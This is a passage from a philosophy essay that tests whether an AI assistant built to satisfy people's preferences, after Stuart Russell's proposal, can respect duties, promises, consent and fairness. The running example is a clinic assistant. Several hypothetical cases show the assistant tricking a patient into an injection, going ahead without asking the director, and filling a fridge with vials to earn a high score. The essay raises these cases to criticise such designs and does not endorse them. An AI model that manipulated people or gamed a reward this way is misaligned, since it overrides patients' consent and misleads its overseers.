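If the assistant sends Ben's file, that is a breach by someone else in the nurse's ranking and is worth −1, while refusing is worth −5. An assistant that satisfies her preferences will therefore commit the violation that she would refuse to commit. It would also expose nine patients to stop her from exposing one, because −9 is better than −10. Her ranking works like a constraint when she acts on it, but like a goal of minimizing her own breaches when the assistant does.

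The nurse can avoid the first result by also having preferences about what others do on her behalf. If she counts a breach by her assistant at −10, then sending Ben's file is worth −10 and the assistant refuses. Many people have such preferences, since we usually blame someone who gets an employee to break a promise on their behalf. But she would need to decide whether the −10 applies when she gave no instruction and never finds out, and how it applies to an assistant that also works for her colleagues.

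Even then, the assistant would send Ben's file to stop her from sending five others, since −10 is better than −50. Ben's right would constrain the assistant as it constrains a person only if the ranking gave special weight to the assistant's own act at the moment of choice. Russell's machine has no interests of its own, so that weight has to come from the nurse's preferences, and she would be rather unusual to want it.

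It is unclear in general whether reasons of this kind pass to a delegate. Bazargan-Forward (2018) discusses a case in which you and two strangers are drowning. You may save yourself instead of the strangers, but may a third party, acting on your behalf, save you instead of them? One argument against this is that the permission essentially refers to you, so it gives the third party no reason to act. The nurse's special reason to keep her own promises refers to her in the same way.

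In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person in the same circumstances. One reason they give is that people can know in advance how a machine will behave, which can change what they do. At the clinic, the same consideration favours refusal, because a journalist who knows that the assistant will give up one file to protect five others has a reason to bribe five clerks whenever he wants a file.

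### Brown's three conditions

Not every theory has a consequentialist counterpart if consequentialism requires a single ranking for everyone. Brown proves this by considering what a theory permits each person to choose. Let *A* be a finite set of possible worlds among which person *i* must choose, and let *R*ᵢ(*A*) be the worlds in *A* that the theory permits her to choose. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking such that *R*ᵢ(*A*) always consists of all and only the top-ranked worlds in *A*. This is true exactly when the theory meets three conditions:

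- Agent neutrality: *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*) for any persons *i* and *j*.
- No moral dilemmas: *R*ᵢ(*A*) is never empty.
- Dominance: if *x* and *y* belong to both *A* and *B*, and *x* is in *R*ᵢ(*A*) but *y* is not, then *y* is not in *R*ᵢ(*B*).

Side constraints violate agent neutrality because they can require different people to choose different outcomes from the same options. If the only options are that the nurse commits a breach or that a clerk does, the nurse must choose the clerk's breach and the clerk must choose the nurse's. Brown considers instead ranking pairs that each consist of a world and a person, but finds that many such rankings would fit the same verdicts equally well. He concludes that agent-relative theories give each person something different to maximise, so there is no single thing, "the good", that everyone should maximise.

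The entire-futures reply is compatible with this conclusion because it starts with a separate ranking for each person. Brown's proof builds a ranking from one person's permissions and uses agent neutrality only to extend it to everyone else. So a theory's verdicts for the nurse alone at a given time need to meet only the other two conditions for a ranking to match them.

Dominance makes ordinary permissions hard to capture in a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who owns two painkillers and needs both to relieve her pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Most people think she may keep the tablets or give them away. Under a ranking, both choices are permissible only if they tie. But if the strangers offered her a cup of tea in return, giving the tablets away would rank higher and she would be obliged to do it, which seems wrong.

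Portmore's solution uses two rankings. One adds up everyone's wellbeing except the agent's, and the other adds up everyone's but counts the agent's ten times. An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on both. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the tablets scores 0 and 10, while giving them away scores 2 and 2. Each act scores higher on one ranking, so the agent may do either. Brown notes that this theory violates dominance. It also needs more than one utility function.

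Another solution is to include the available alternatives in the outcome, as with the last apple. The same world then never appears in two different choices, so the ranking can contain a separate tie whenever two acts are permissible. Brown rules this out by assuming that any finite set of worlds could be somebody's options, though he admits that this is unrealistic. The drawback is that from a ranking made up of such ties, the assistant could learn what the owner may do with her tablets but not what she wants to do with them.

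### Cases in which every option is wrong

Some moral theories violate Brown's second condition by allowing dilemmas. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* uses Peter Vallentyne's example of David, who has promised to telephone both his wife and a friend at exactly 5 pm. A theory might forbid everything David can do, or require both calls although he can make only one. In a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, at least one option is ranked at least as high as every other, and a consequentialist has to permit it.

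Dreier replies that theories with dilemmas are implausible, so they are not counterexamples to a thesis about plausible theories. Martin Peterson proposes a cyclic ranking in which A is ranked above B, B above C and C above A. Each option is wrong because another is ranked above it. But no utility function can represent this ranking, because a cycle violates transitivity.

Portmore describes two kinds of dilemma that consequentialists can allow. In one, God promises to make total wellbeing equal to whatever whole number someone names, so a higher number would always have been better. In the other, the ranking depends on what people actually do. Suppose only the preferences of people who actually exist count, and a couple want a child who would strongly prefer never to have been born. If they have the child, its preference counts and they should not have had it. If they do not, no such preference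 counts against their own, and they should have had it.

David's case resembles neither, since he has few options and neither call affects who exists. Suikkanen examines five ways of building dilemmas into consequentialism, including Portmore's second, and argues that each either finds dilemmas in the wrong places or relies on assumptions with no independent support. One theory treats keeping promises and avoiding pain as incomparable, and forbids any option that is not at least as good as all the others. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon will give her 20 years of excruciating pain if you go. Staying away is obviously right, yet this theory forbids it. Another theory forbids every outcome below some threshold of goodness. If letting go of a button breaks Timothy's arm and holding it down kills five billion people, both outcomes may fall below the threshold,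 though you should clearly let go.

One could adjust the theory to exclude these cases, but only by relying on prior judgements about which cases are dilemmas. Suikkanen therefore concludes that consequentialists can match theories that allow dilemmas but cannot vindicate our intuitions about dilemmas. David's ranking omits the verdict that he acts wrongly whomever he calls. For an assistant, this practical loss seems small, because the verdict matters more for judging David than for advising him. If he asks whom to call, the assistant has to recommend something, and his ranking can favour futures in which he apologises to the other person.

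### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, thinks consequentializing fails even for standard theories such as Kant's and Aristotle's. Hurley uses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee, though not for the reasons a decent person would. Similarly, according to Kantians, Kant's self-interested shopkeeper does the right thing but fails to act as duty requires, because he does not act out of respect for the moral law.

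A ranking based only on which act someone performs matches just the first of these verdicts. If the outcome also includes the agent's reasons, the ranking matches both, but Hurley argues that it then merely repeats the Kantian theory and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. Portmore's version of Kantian ethics covers only which act is right, whatever the motive. Hurley replies that acting rightly requires more than doing the right thing, just as knowledge requires holding a true belief for good reasons, since a belief can be true by luck.

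This objection matters more to consequentialists than to defenders of the entire-futures reply, who need only the verdicts to match. People's reasons are part of an entire future, so the nurse can prefer one in which she keeps Ben's file private out of respect for him. The assistant's position is more awkward, since it keeps the file private because somebody prefers this, which on the Kantian view makes it rather like the shopkeeper. If Ben wants others to respect his privacy for his own sake, keeping his file private may not give him everything he wants.

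### Infinite weights and small risks

Brown considers only the actual results of acts, but an assistant can't set probabilities aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own duty-based theory so that he can use decision theory when information is imperfect. The entire-futures reply must also work with decision theory in such cases, and absolute duties make that hard.

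If the nurse counts her own breach as −10 and each breach by others as −1, she will not trade Ben's file to prevent nine breaches by others but will trade it to prevent eleven. Enough breaches by others will outweigh any finite penalty on her own, as long as each still counts −1. For absolute prohibitions, Dreier suggests a lexically prior weight. The nurse compares futures first by how many breaches she commits and considers everything else only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letters only when the first are the same. This ranking is complete and transitive, so it works well enough when outcomes are certain.

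When lotteries are included, ranking a breach of privacy as infinitely worse than a missed coffee violates continuity, another axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Let A be a shift with a cup of coffee, B the same shift without coffee, and C a shift on which she breaches Ben's privacy. If the breach is infinitely worse than missing a coffee, no such probability exists. She would give up coffee permanently if fetching it carried a one-in-a-billion risk of dropping Ben's file where someone might read it.

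Higher stakes make this worse. Suppose the nurse gives the same absolute weight to leaks caused by the assistant, and the assistant must send a hundred patients' records to a hospital before the patients can be treated. A fast network has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaking the records. A slow network halves that chance, but fifty of the patients will die waiting. A lexical ranking chooses the slow network, because the deaths count only if the chances of a leak are equal. If she instead gives a leak a utility of minus infinity, both networks have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the calculation no longer ranks one above the other.

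If the assistant ignored every risk below some threshold, such as one in a million, those risks would still add up over many acts. Ten million independent acts, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a leak, have about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one leak.

A finite alternative is to let further breaches by others count for less and less. Suppose *n* of them together count −9*n*/(*n* + 1). Five then count −7.5 and a million almost −9, but no number of them reaches the −10 of the nurse's own breach. She will never do what she is sure is a breach to prevent theirs, and her preferences satisfy continuity. However, she hardly cares whether others commit a thousand breaches or a million. Her prohibition also weakens when she is unsure whether an act would be a breach. If there is a 20 per cent chance that Ben has agreed to let the journalist see his file, handing it over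 has an expected value of −8, and she will do so to prevent nine breaches by others, which count −8.1. Whenever the chance that she is wronging Ben is below nine in ten, preventing enough breaches by others will outweigh the risk of wronging him.

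## Is a duty captured by a preference that it be done?

On Monday the nurse promised Ana the clinic's next dose. It arrives on Tuesday, when Ben needs it just as much as she does. Suppose the nurse's ranking of futures gives the right verdict in this and every other case, so an assistant following it will give Ana the dose. The ranking replaces "I owe Ana the dose I promised her" with "I prefer futures in which I keep my promise to Ana". Whether this loses anything depends on whether a duty is more than a verdict about what to do.

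James Dreier thinks only a moral theory's verdicts matter, so a duty-based theory and a ranking of outcomes that agrees with it about every act are the same theory in different notation. Suppose one person says that equality helps to make an act right, and another says that equality makes the outcome good. If both give it the same weight in every choice, Dreier thinks they differ only in wording.

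S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, replies with a theory sketched by Robert Nozick, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, whereas the ban on sacrifice only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory has a reason to call happiness "good" and the ban something else, and a single ranking would hide that difference.

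### Wrong because it ranks low?

Ana and Ben need the dose equally, so giving it to Ben would do just as much for people's health. If that future still ranks lower, the obvious reason is that the nurse would be breaking her promise. But then the ranking cannot be what makes breaking it wrong. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) objects on these grounds that consequentialists who rank an act low because it is wrong have the explanation backwards.

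Consequentialists can answer that the act is bad in itself. Muñoz thinks this answer takes away their reason for being consequentialists. Many people find it hard to see how producing the best outcome could ever be wrong, and he traces this to the view that acting is just aiming to produce some outcome. Suppose a villain can make people vanish by willing it. In one case, five people will vanish unless he makes a sixth vanish, so he does. In another, all six are about to vanish, he can save either the five or the one, and he saves the five. Five people survive and one vanishes in both cases, so on this view he has done the same thing. Anyone who thinks the first act is worse must accept that acts are also responses to a situation, in this case to whether the sixth person was already in danger. Facts such as "I promised" or "she has a right" can then count against an act directly, even if its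 outcome is the best available.

An entire future includes Monday's promise, so a ranking of futures can depend on how the nurse responds to it on Tuesday. Muñoz points out that anyone who appeals to the past this way admits that the past bears directly on what to do. This is awkward for a consequentialist, but a defender of the entire-futures reply can accept it, because the reply doesn't include the claim that a low rank makes an act wrong. The nurse can think she must keep her promise because she made it, and rank the futures accordingly.

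The assistant then learns the nurse's conclusion but not her reasons. Schroeder describes acts that are wrong although they have better results than some permitted alternative, such as a doctor vaccinating children without their parents' knowledge. A ranking that matches these verdicts has to put the doctor's act below the least good permitted one, perhaps level with giving slightly too little to charity. But the parents can complain that the doctor deceived them, and perhaps demand an apology, while no particular person can complain about the shortfall in the donation. The nurse could add preferences about apologies, but someone who understood why each act was wrong could work out who should get one without being told.

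Some moral ideas concern facts that are the same in every future, so futures cannot be ranked by them. Frances Kamm, whom Schroeder cites, bases constraints on people's inviolability, meaning their status as beings whom others may not treat in certain ways. Ana has this status even in futures where the nurse violates her, so a preference among futures can only be about the violations.

In practice, people may leave out even a concern that a ranking could easily include. Schroeder's example is the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of population health that economists use to compare the cost-effectiveness of treatments. In a 1996 explanation of how to construct it, Christopher Murray cited much evidence that people care how health is distributed. But he left distribution out because the evidence was conflicting and the basis for the concern was contentious. Economists knew how to include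 it, but the simplest version was the default, and Murray wanted a consensus before changing it.

### When the nurse stops caring

Suppose that on Tuesday morning the nurse stops caring about keeping promises, though she remembers the ones she has made. She now ranks Ben getting the dose as high as Ana getting it, or higher if she likes him more. Most people would say that she still owes Ana the dose. Kant called moral requirements categorical because they apply to people whatever they want.

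Ana, however, can end the duty by telling the nurse to give the dose to Ben. The nurse's preference can be worded to allow for this: "that I keep my promise unless Ana releases me". But however it is worded, the nurse could stop having the preference and still be bound by her promise, because she cannot release herself from it.

A defender could say that the nurse's ranking on Monday overrides her ranking on Tuesday, since on Monday she may well have wanted to keep the promise even if she later stopped caring. But an assistant that always favoured Monday's ranking would also have to carry out any whim she had on Monday and has since dropped. The promise differs from the whim because it gave Ana a claim on the nurse.

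Ana's own preference looks more promising, since she wants the dose, but Ben wants it just as much. If Ana also wants people to keep their promises to her, her preferences would outweigh Ben's, but he may want just as strongly that nobody promise away a dose before seeing who needs it.

The assistant could instead go by what the nurse would prefer if she were fully informed. But she already knows the facts and still doesn't care. If "fully informed" also means caring about what she ought to care about, we need to know her duties before we can say what she would prefer.

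Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) questions whether duties have this much authority. Rules of etiquette also apply to people who do not care about them, but we don't usually conclude that such people have a reason to obey. Foot thought the same might be true of morality. On Foot's view, the indifferent nurse acts wrongly but may have no reason to act otherwise. Even so, the verdict on the nurse's act stays the same when her ranking changes, so her ranking matches the verdict only while she cares.

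### Sympathy and commitment

When the nurse does care, she may do so for different reasons. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If the nurse keeps her promise because she is miserable at the thought of Ana going without, she acts from sympathy. If she keeps it because she thinks she ought to, and would do so even if it made her worse off, she acts from commitment. The two are easy to confuse because a conscientious person may also feel terrible about breaking her word. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that they differ in the reason for the choice, not in the welfare the person expects from it.

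A ranking of entire futures can show this difference if it includes a future in which the nurse gives the dose to Ben and takes a pill that removes all her distress. If she only wanted to avoid the distress, she should rank this future equal to the one in which she keeps her promise. If she was committed to the promise, she will rank it lower, because she has still broken the promise.

Sen thought commitment needs more structure than a single preference ranking, and proposed metarankings, or rankings of rankings. The nurse might have one ranking that reflects her own interests and another that reflects her duties, and think it better to act on the second. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), Hausman replies that Sen started from the wrong idea of preference. Sen took economists to mean by "preference" either what makes a person better off or what she chooses, and Hausman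 had already rejected both definitions in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* (2012). Abigail can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while correctly believing that the result will not affect her interests. And someone may choose the option she prefers less because she wrongly believes that the other isn't available.

For Hausman, a preference is a person's comparison of alternatives in light of everything she considers relevant to the choice. He argues that economists use preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, to explain what people choose. If the nurse's ranking left out her moral commitments, economists using it would wrongly predict that she gives the dose to Ben whenever that suits her. He concludes that commitment is already part of preference, so Sen's second ranking is unnecessary.

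Hausman also concludes that, strictly speaking, people can only have preferences between complete states of the world. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one, for example, depends on what he had for dinner, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop will drip on his suit. This conclusion is close to Russell's definition, and it gives the first premise of the entire-futures reply support from outside AI. But Hausman thinks nobody could produce a complete ranking of these states, because they would first have to settle how all the competing considerations weigh against each other. The nurse would have to decide how much her promise matters before she had a complete ranking to give the assistant, so the ranking could record her decision but she could not have used it to decide.

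### Preferring what is worse for oneself

If preferences include commitments, satisfying them is not the same as doing a person good. Some philosophers had identified a person's self-interest with what she most wants to do, all things considered, when she knows the facts. Overvold (1980) objects in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* that this makes self-sacrifice impossible. To sacrifice herself, a person must voluntarily and knowingly do something that is worse for her than an alternative. But if she does it voluntarily and knowingly, it is what she most wants to do, so on this definition it is best for her. Overvold uses "want" broadly enough to cover acting from a sense of duty, much as Hausman does with "preference".

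In Overvold's example, a father wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. He takes his own life, disguising it as an accident, so that his life insurance will pay for it. In the alternative, as *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) describes it, he lives a long and mostly satisfying life and his sons do a little less well. The father gets the future he prefers, but it would be absurd to say he did what was best for himself.

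Overvold's remedy is to count toward a person's interest only her desires for things that logically require her to exist at the time. The sons' graduation does not qualify, since it can happen without their father. The remedy works less well for duties. "That I keep my promise to Ana" requires the nurse to exist, so it counts. If she wants to keep the promise more than she wants her career, Overvold's test still seems to put keeping it in her interest, even if doing so ruins her career. Preferences about what *I* do also allowed a ranking to match constraints, so the remedy fails for many of the preferences that the entire-futures reply relies on.

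Heathwood scores each life by adding up the desires it would satisfy as it went along and subtracting those it would frustrate, rather than by asking the father which life he prefers. To take invented numbers, the short life might score 30 − 10 = 20 and the long one 200 − 60 = 140. The long life is then better for the father, and he gives it up knowingly. Heathwood uses the example of a good Samaritan to answer the objection that nobody who vividly grasped these totals would choose the lower one. She can have either a life of decadence that she would enjoy, with misery for everyone else, or a life of toil that she would hate, in which everyone else flourishes. She can know that the first contains far more satisfied desires of her own and still prefer the second.

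This rescues the idea that a good life consists in getting what one wants, but not a measure of wellbeing based on Russell's rankings. He has people rank complete futures, and Overvold's argument refutes the use of such rankings to measure wellbeing. The defender should accept that the father got what he preferred and that it was bad for him. This is a problem for Russell, who calls machines beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. An assistant that helped the father with his plan would be beneficial in this sense.

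The strength of a preference is also a poor guide to what other people owe someone. T. M. Scanlon, in *Preference and Urgency* (1975), imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon argues that the man still has a weaker claim to help with the monument than he would have to help with getting enough to eat. Suppose the man values the monument at 10 and the food at 6, and the clinic's charity fund can pay for only one. An assistant that follows his preferences would pay for the monument. Most charities would buy the food, and could do so without thinking that he was confused about what he wanted or that his religion was silly.

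The strength of a duty can likewise differ from the strength of a person's preference for fulfilling it. The nurse may care intensely about keeping a promise to water someone's plants and hardly at all about keeping a promise to sit with a dying patient. The numbers in her ranking then measure how much she cares about each promise rather than how much she owes.

### Wanting to be treated with respect

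The duties so far have been the nurse's, but there is also the question of how the assistant itself treats people. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) argues on Kantian grounds that Russell's design would treat a person's rational agency merely as a means. The paper is a short conference abstract built around one case, in which a patient refuses a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, although she knows the treatment would be better for her overall. The machine may decide that she "really" wants the treatment and then force or manipulate her into having it. A machine that respected her would start from her refusal and only then try to help her with the fear. Wright thinks a preference-satisfying machine would start from the treatment instead. It would help with the fear in order to get the treatment done, and would value her choosing it only as a means to her overall good.

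Wright also claims that the economic theory behind Russell's proposal has to treat the refusal as a mistake that better information would correct. Russell can explain the refusal in other ways, since he accepts that people often act against their own preferences out of emotion or short-sightedness. This makes Wright's worry more pressing, because a machine that can attribute a refusal to fear could too easily discount it.

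The natural answer is that people's preferences include being treated with respect. Suppose Ana refuses a painful injection. She assigns a value of 10 to having it by her own choice, 4 to going without it because the assistant accepted her refusal, and 2 to having it because the assistant tricked her. An assistant that knows these values may try to persuade her honestly, but it will not trick her. Wright considers a patient with a strong preference against manipulation, and replies that the machine would at best treat her like a child who refuses to take her medicine. This seems too harsh in Ana's case, because the assistant lets her go without an injection it knows she needs, which parents don't usually do.

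Wright's comparison fits Ben better. Suppose he values the same three futures at 10, 4 and 7. He dislikes being tricked less than he dislikes going without the injection, so the assistant tricks him if persuasion fails. Ben has not agreed to this and may never have thought about it, though a defender might say it is what he wants. Consent is something Ben has to give, so he does not consent just by having a preference.

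He might also prefer that the assistant never act without his consent, which would change the numbers. But people without that preference still seem to have the right to refuse.

Uncertainty gives Ben some protection, because an assistant in Russell's assistance game often has a reason to ask when it is uncertain. But once the assistant is certain that the clinic's director would welcome its plan, asking her first and going ahead without telling her are both worth 10, so it no longer has a reason to ask. If she values being asked at 1, asking is worth 11. If asking also causes a delay that lowers the value by 2, however, it is worth only 9, and the assistant goes ahead without her. A respectful colleague who knew exactly what she would say might still ask, because the decision was hers.

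Ana may also care why the assistant accepts her refusal, as Ben might care why it keeps his file private. Wright's proposal cannot fully satisfy Ana, since Wright holds that we can program machines to do what is right but not to choose it freely for the reason that it is right. A machine built on Wright's proposal could still behave differently from Russell's. It could treat Ben's refusal as settling what it may do to him, even if it was sure that he would rather be tricked than go without.

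## Does the reply leave preference satisfaction with any content?

Whenever a critic has named something that a preference-satisfying machine would miss, the defender has been able to add a preference for it. Ana can prefer that nobody trick her, and the nurse can prefer that the assistant decide what heads means before it looks at the coin. If the defender can always do this, then perhaps no moral concern could ever count against the proposal, because the proposal no longer rules anything out.

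The suspicion poses a dilemma. If preferences cover only a person's own life and interests, an instruction to satisfy them gives the clinic's assistant definite guidance. Ana and Ben both want the dose and need it equally, so the assistant should make sure that one of them gets it, and how it chooses does not matter. But this leaves out the coin toss, the nurse's promise and everything else the critics were worried about. If preferences also include moral convictions and concern for others, they cover the toss and the promise, but also anything else a person could want, such as the visitor's wish that Ben go without. And if every possible way of behaving would satisfy some possible preference, an instruction to satisfy preferences looks empty.

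### A utility function for any policy

There is a short proof that seems to confirm the suspicion. A policy specifies what an agent does after each possible course of events. Take any policy, however odd, and call it π. Then give each entire future *f* a number:

*u*(*f*) = 1 if every act of the agent in *f* is the one π prescribes, and *u*(*f*) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to end up in a future worth 1, however coins land and whether or not medicines work, so its expected utility is 1. An agent that departs from π with probability *q* has an expected utility of

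(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0 = 1 − *q*.

No policy does better than π, and any policy that might depart from it does worse. So every policy maximises some utility function.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a version of this construction that gives one point for each act that fits the policy, instead of a single point for a perfect record. According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, others had made the underlying observation before him. The article gives the example of a creature that just twitches, and so maximises a function that ranks futures by whether it twitches in exactly that way.

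Suppose the clinic's assistant gives the dose to Ana whenever she and Ben need it equally. It maximises a function that assigns 1 to futures in which it always does this and 0 to all others. A function for an assistant that always tosses a fair coin is just as easy to construct. The table compares both functions with the values the nurse placed on a single dose.

| Policy when needs are equal | Function built for "always Ana" | Function built for "always toss" | The nurse's values |
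|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Give the dose to Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Ben learns only that the assistant maximises expected utility, he cannot tell whether he will ever get a dose.

The construction works because an entire future includes the agent's own acts. If a utility function could depend only on who was well at the end of the shift, many policies would maximise one only if it were indifferent between them and their rivals. Including the agent's acts allows a utility function to favour the nurse's coin toss, but it also means that, for any other policy, some utility function favours it.

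### Does consistency rule anything out?

Many people who write about AI have thought that we can learn more than this from expected utility theory. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument they rely on, which he traces to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose an agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, and pays a penny each time. It ends up with an apple again, but three pence poorer. According to the argument, any agent that violates the axioms of expected utility can be exploited through a series of trades like this one, and advanced AI systems will be too competent to let this happen, so they will behave as if they were maximising expected utility. The results behind this argument are often called coherence theorems.

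Bales rejects every step. Nobody has shown that an agent that violates continuity can be led into a certain loss. The nearest result is that some such agents will pay a fixed penny to avoid a risk, however small, much as the nurse with an absolute duty would give up coffee. Competent agents may also tolerate being exploitable in principle. Companies compete fiercely, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X even when every member's own preferences are transitive. Even if every step succeeded, the conclusion would be uninformative. The fruit trader may prefer a banana at the first trade to an apple at the first trade, a carrot at the second to a banana at the second, and an apple at the third to a carrot at the third. These preferences are not circular if the outcomes include the time.

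To explain an agent's choices, we can assign it probabilities as freely as utilities. An assistant that always picks Ana could in theory care a lot about Ben but be convinced that the dose would poison him.

Elliott Thornley objects that there are no coherence theorems of the kind the argument needs. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, contains nothing about exploitation. He concentrates on completeness, the axiom that a person must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Someone may be unable to rank teaching against surgery, and a small rise in a teacher's pay may not help her decide, as it would if she were indifferent. She might then swap a teaching job for a surgical one, and later swap that for the same teaching job at lower pay. Thornley points out that she can avoid this loss while her preferences remain incomplete, by refusing any option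 that is worse than one she has already turned down. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness does work if the aim is to model how AI systems behave rather than how they reach decisions.

Richard Ngo distinguishes two ways to define the outcomes that preferences rank. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at a moment, someone who pays to travel in a circle has inconsistent preferences. But many reasonable aims cannot be expressed as preferences about snapshots, because a snapshot of today may contain no trace of a promise made last year. If outcomes are whole histories, these aims can be expressed, but any series of actions is then consistent with some ranking of histories. This closely resembles the dilemma about narrow and broad preferences.

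The result at the clinic is even less welcome, because the tests of consistency never count against favouring Ana and can count against being fair. If the outcomes record only who got the dose, the assistant that always favours Ana satisfies all the axioms, while the nurse violates independence, as in Diamond's objection. If the outcomes are entire futures, both satisfy the axioms.

AI Impacts nevertheless maintains that coherence arguments imply some force towards goal-directed behaviour, and Bales allows that a risk of exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility. Both may be right about how such systems will develop. But an assistant determined to give every dose to Ana is already fully goal-directed, so goal-directedness does not ensure that Ben gets any.

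### The dentist who writes poetry

A similar worry arises for theories about people. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper asks whether the principle that rational agents maximise utility can be both universal, covering everything people do on purpose, and non-vacuous, so that somebody could fail to follow it. She imagines a man who has ordered all his ends consistently and then pursues an end that conflicts with that order. A utility theorist could call him irrational, but irrationality was supposed to consist in failing to order one's ends, and he did order his. The theorist could instead say that he must have rearranged his priorities, but then whatever he does will fit them. The remaining option is to say that the conflicting end is not really his, or that he is not really acting, but then no action of his can conflict with his priorities.

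Piper's chapter on *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* gives the example of Sylvester, who decides that being a rich dentist would make him happier overall than being a poet. But he finds himself writing poems, going to readings, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his practice. This troubles him deeply, and he regrets the cavities he will not fill. Writing poems is plainly something he does. If he knows that he is sacrificing his happiness, saying that his priorities have changed to fit the poems would make it impossible for him ever to act against his priorities.

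The principle could avoid this if it made maximising utility an end in its own right, one that always comes first. Piper argues that this version is inconsistent. To rank maximising utility above her other ends, an agent has to compare it with them. She can do that only if she could rationally give it up, which she could never do if it always came first. Piper concludes that the principle is vacuous, inconsistent or limited in scope. She accepts the limited version, since people do sometimes set out to maximise utility, and she says that her criticisms have no bearing on the theory's use in free-market economics, for which its formal version was intended.

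Her charge of inconsistency does not seem to affect Russell, because his principle gives machines an objective and he does not claim that maximising utility is one of people's own ends. He also avoids the charge of vacuity, because he holds that people sometimes act against their preferences. He can say that Sylvester prefers dentistry and writes poems anyway. An assistant could also accept this and keep reminding Sylvester about his patients.

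Someone who treats whatever a person does as proof of what she preferred can no longer give this answer. Appealing to hidden motives does not help much either. Piper reports that utility theorists sometimes explain cases like Sylvester's by unconscious, destructive desires, which allow an agent to act intentionally and still fail to maximise utility. This could be right about some people, but if the only evidence for Sylvester's hidden desire is the poetry it is meant to explain, a theorist could invent a similar desire for anything he might have done.

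### Some utility function, or what these people prefer

Two statements about the assistant are easy to confuse:

- It maximises some utility function over entire futures.
- It should maximise what the people it affects actually prefer.

The proof shows that every assistant maximises some utility function, because we can choose the function after seeing what the assistant does. It does not follow that every assistant maximises a given function, and we can't choose the nurse's ranking to fit the assistant. By the nurse's own values, shown in the last column of the table, the assistant that always picks Ana does worse than the one that tosses a coin.

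The broad reading of preferences therefore escapes the dilemma. It does not limit what people could prefer, but an instruction to satisfy their actual preferences still excludes a great deal. Similarly, telling a waiter to bring each guest what she ordered is a definite instruction even if the kitchen can cook anything.

The instruction rules out any goal that no affected person has. Suppose the assistant favours Ana because a programmer once used her name in a test, or fills the fridge with vials because a full fridge used to earn it a high score. If nobody wants these things, it should stop. It should also stop saving the director time once she no longer cares about that. If a nurse wants a real toss, the assistant may not announce one that never happened. If she prefers a toss and everybody else is indifferent, it may not simply pick Ana.

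Some of these exclusions are controversial, which shows that the principle isn't empty. If a rare orchid grows on the clinic's roof and nobody would care whether it lived, directly or for the sake of anything else, the principle implies that the assistant has no reason to water it. People who think orchids matter in themselves will reject this, as will those who think God's commands bind us whatever we want.

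The instruction gives the assistant less guidance when the rankings have gaps. If a woman really cannot rank teaching against surgery, her preferences still rule out a worse-paid version of the same teaching job, but they do not determine which career the assistant should help her enter. When several people are affected, their preferences do not determine what the assistant should do until somebody decides how to combine their rankings.

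A defender who answers the emptiness objection this way must accept that claims about people's preferences can be false. She may think that Ben, who says he does not mind being put last, would want a toss if he had not learned to expect so little. That may be true, and talking to Ben or learning about people like him could support it. But if she insists that he wants a toss whatever he says, does or would say on reflection, she is treating him as Piper's opponents treat Sylvester. The firm that sold the clinic its assistant could claim in the same way that the staff must want it to favour Ana, because they have not switched it off. To conclude that people want something, the assistant would need evidence that could have shown they wanted something else.

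### Is the visitor mistaken?

Suppose everyone affected by the assistant at some other clinic, including Ben, prefers that Ben go last because of where his family comes from. The instruction to satisfy preferences then requires the assistant to put Ben last. The instruction is therefore not empty, but all its moral content comes from what people happen to want. It does not imply that people who want unfairness are making a mistake.

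Preference satisfaction can account for some mistakes. The visitor may believe that Ben's family brought an infection into the town, and he may change his mind when he learns that they did not. His preferences may be circular, so he cannot satisfy them all. But he may also have true beliefs and a consistent ranking and still want Ben to go without.

Piper discusses the general problem in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, where one of her examples is a person whose end is to spend the evenings howling at the moon. This seems irrational in itself, but the theory that rationality consists in maximising utility cannot explain why. On this theory, she argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, we cannot use reason to assess whether our final ends are rational. What the visitor wants is worse, because it wrongs somebody, and the theory cannot explain that either.

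The nurse's opposing preference might outweigh the visitor's, but that would not make the visitor mistaken. A juror outvoted by the other eleven may still be right about the verdict. Likewise, if the visitor is wrong about how to treat Ben, other people's agreement does not make him right.

### Neutrality as a design choice

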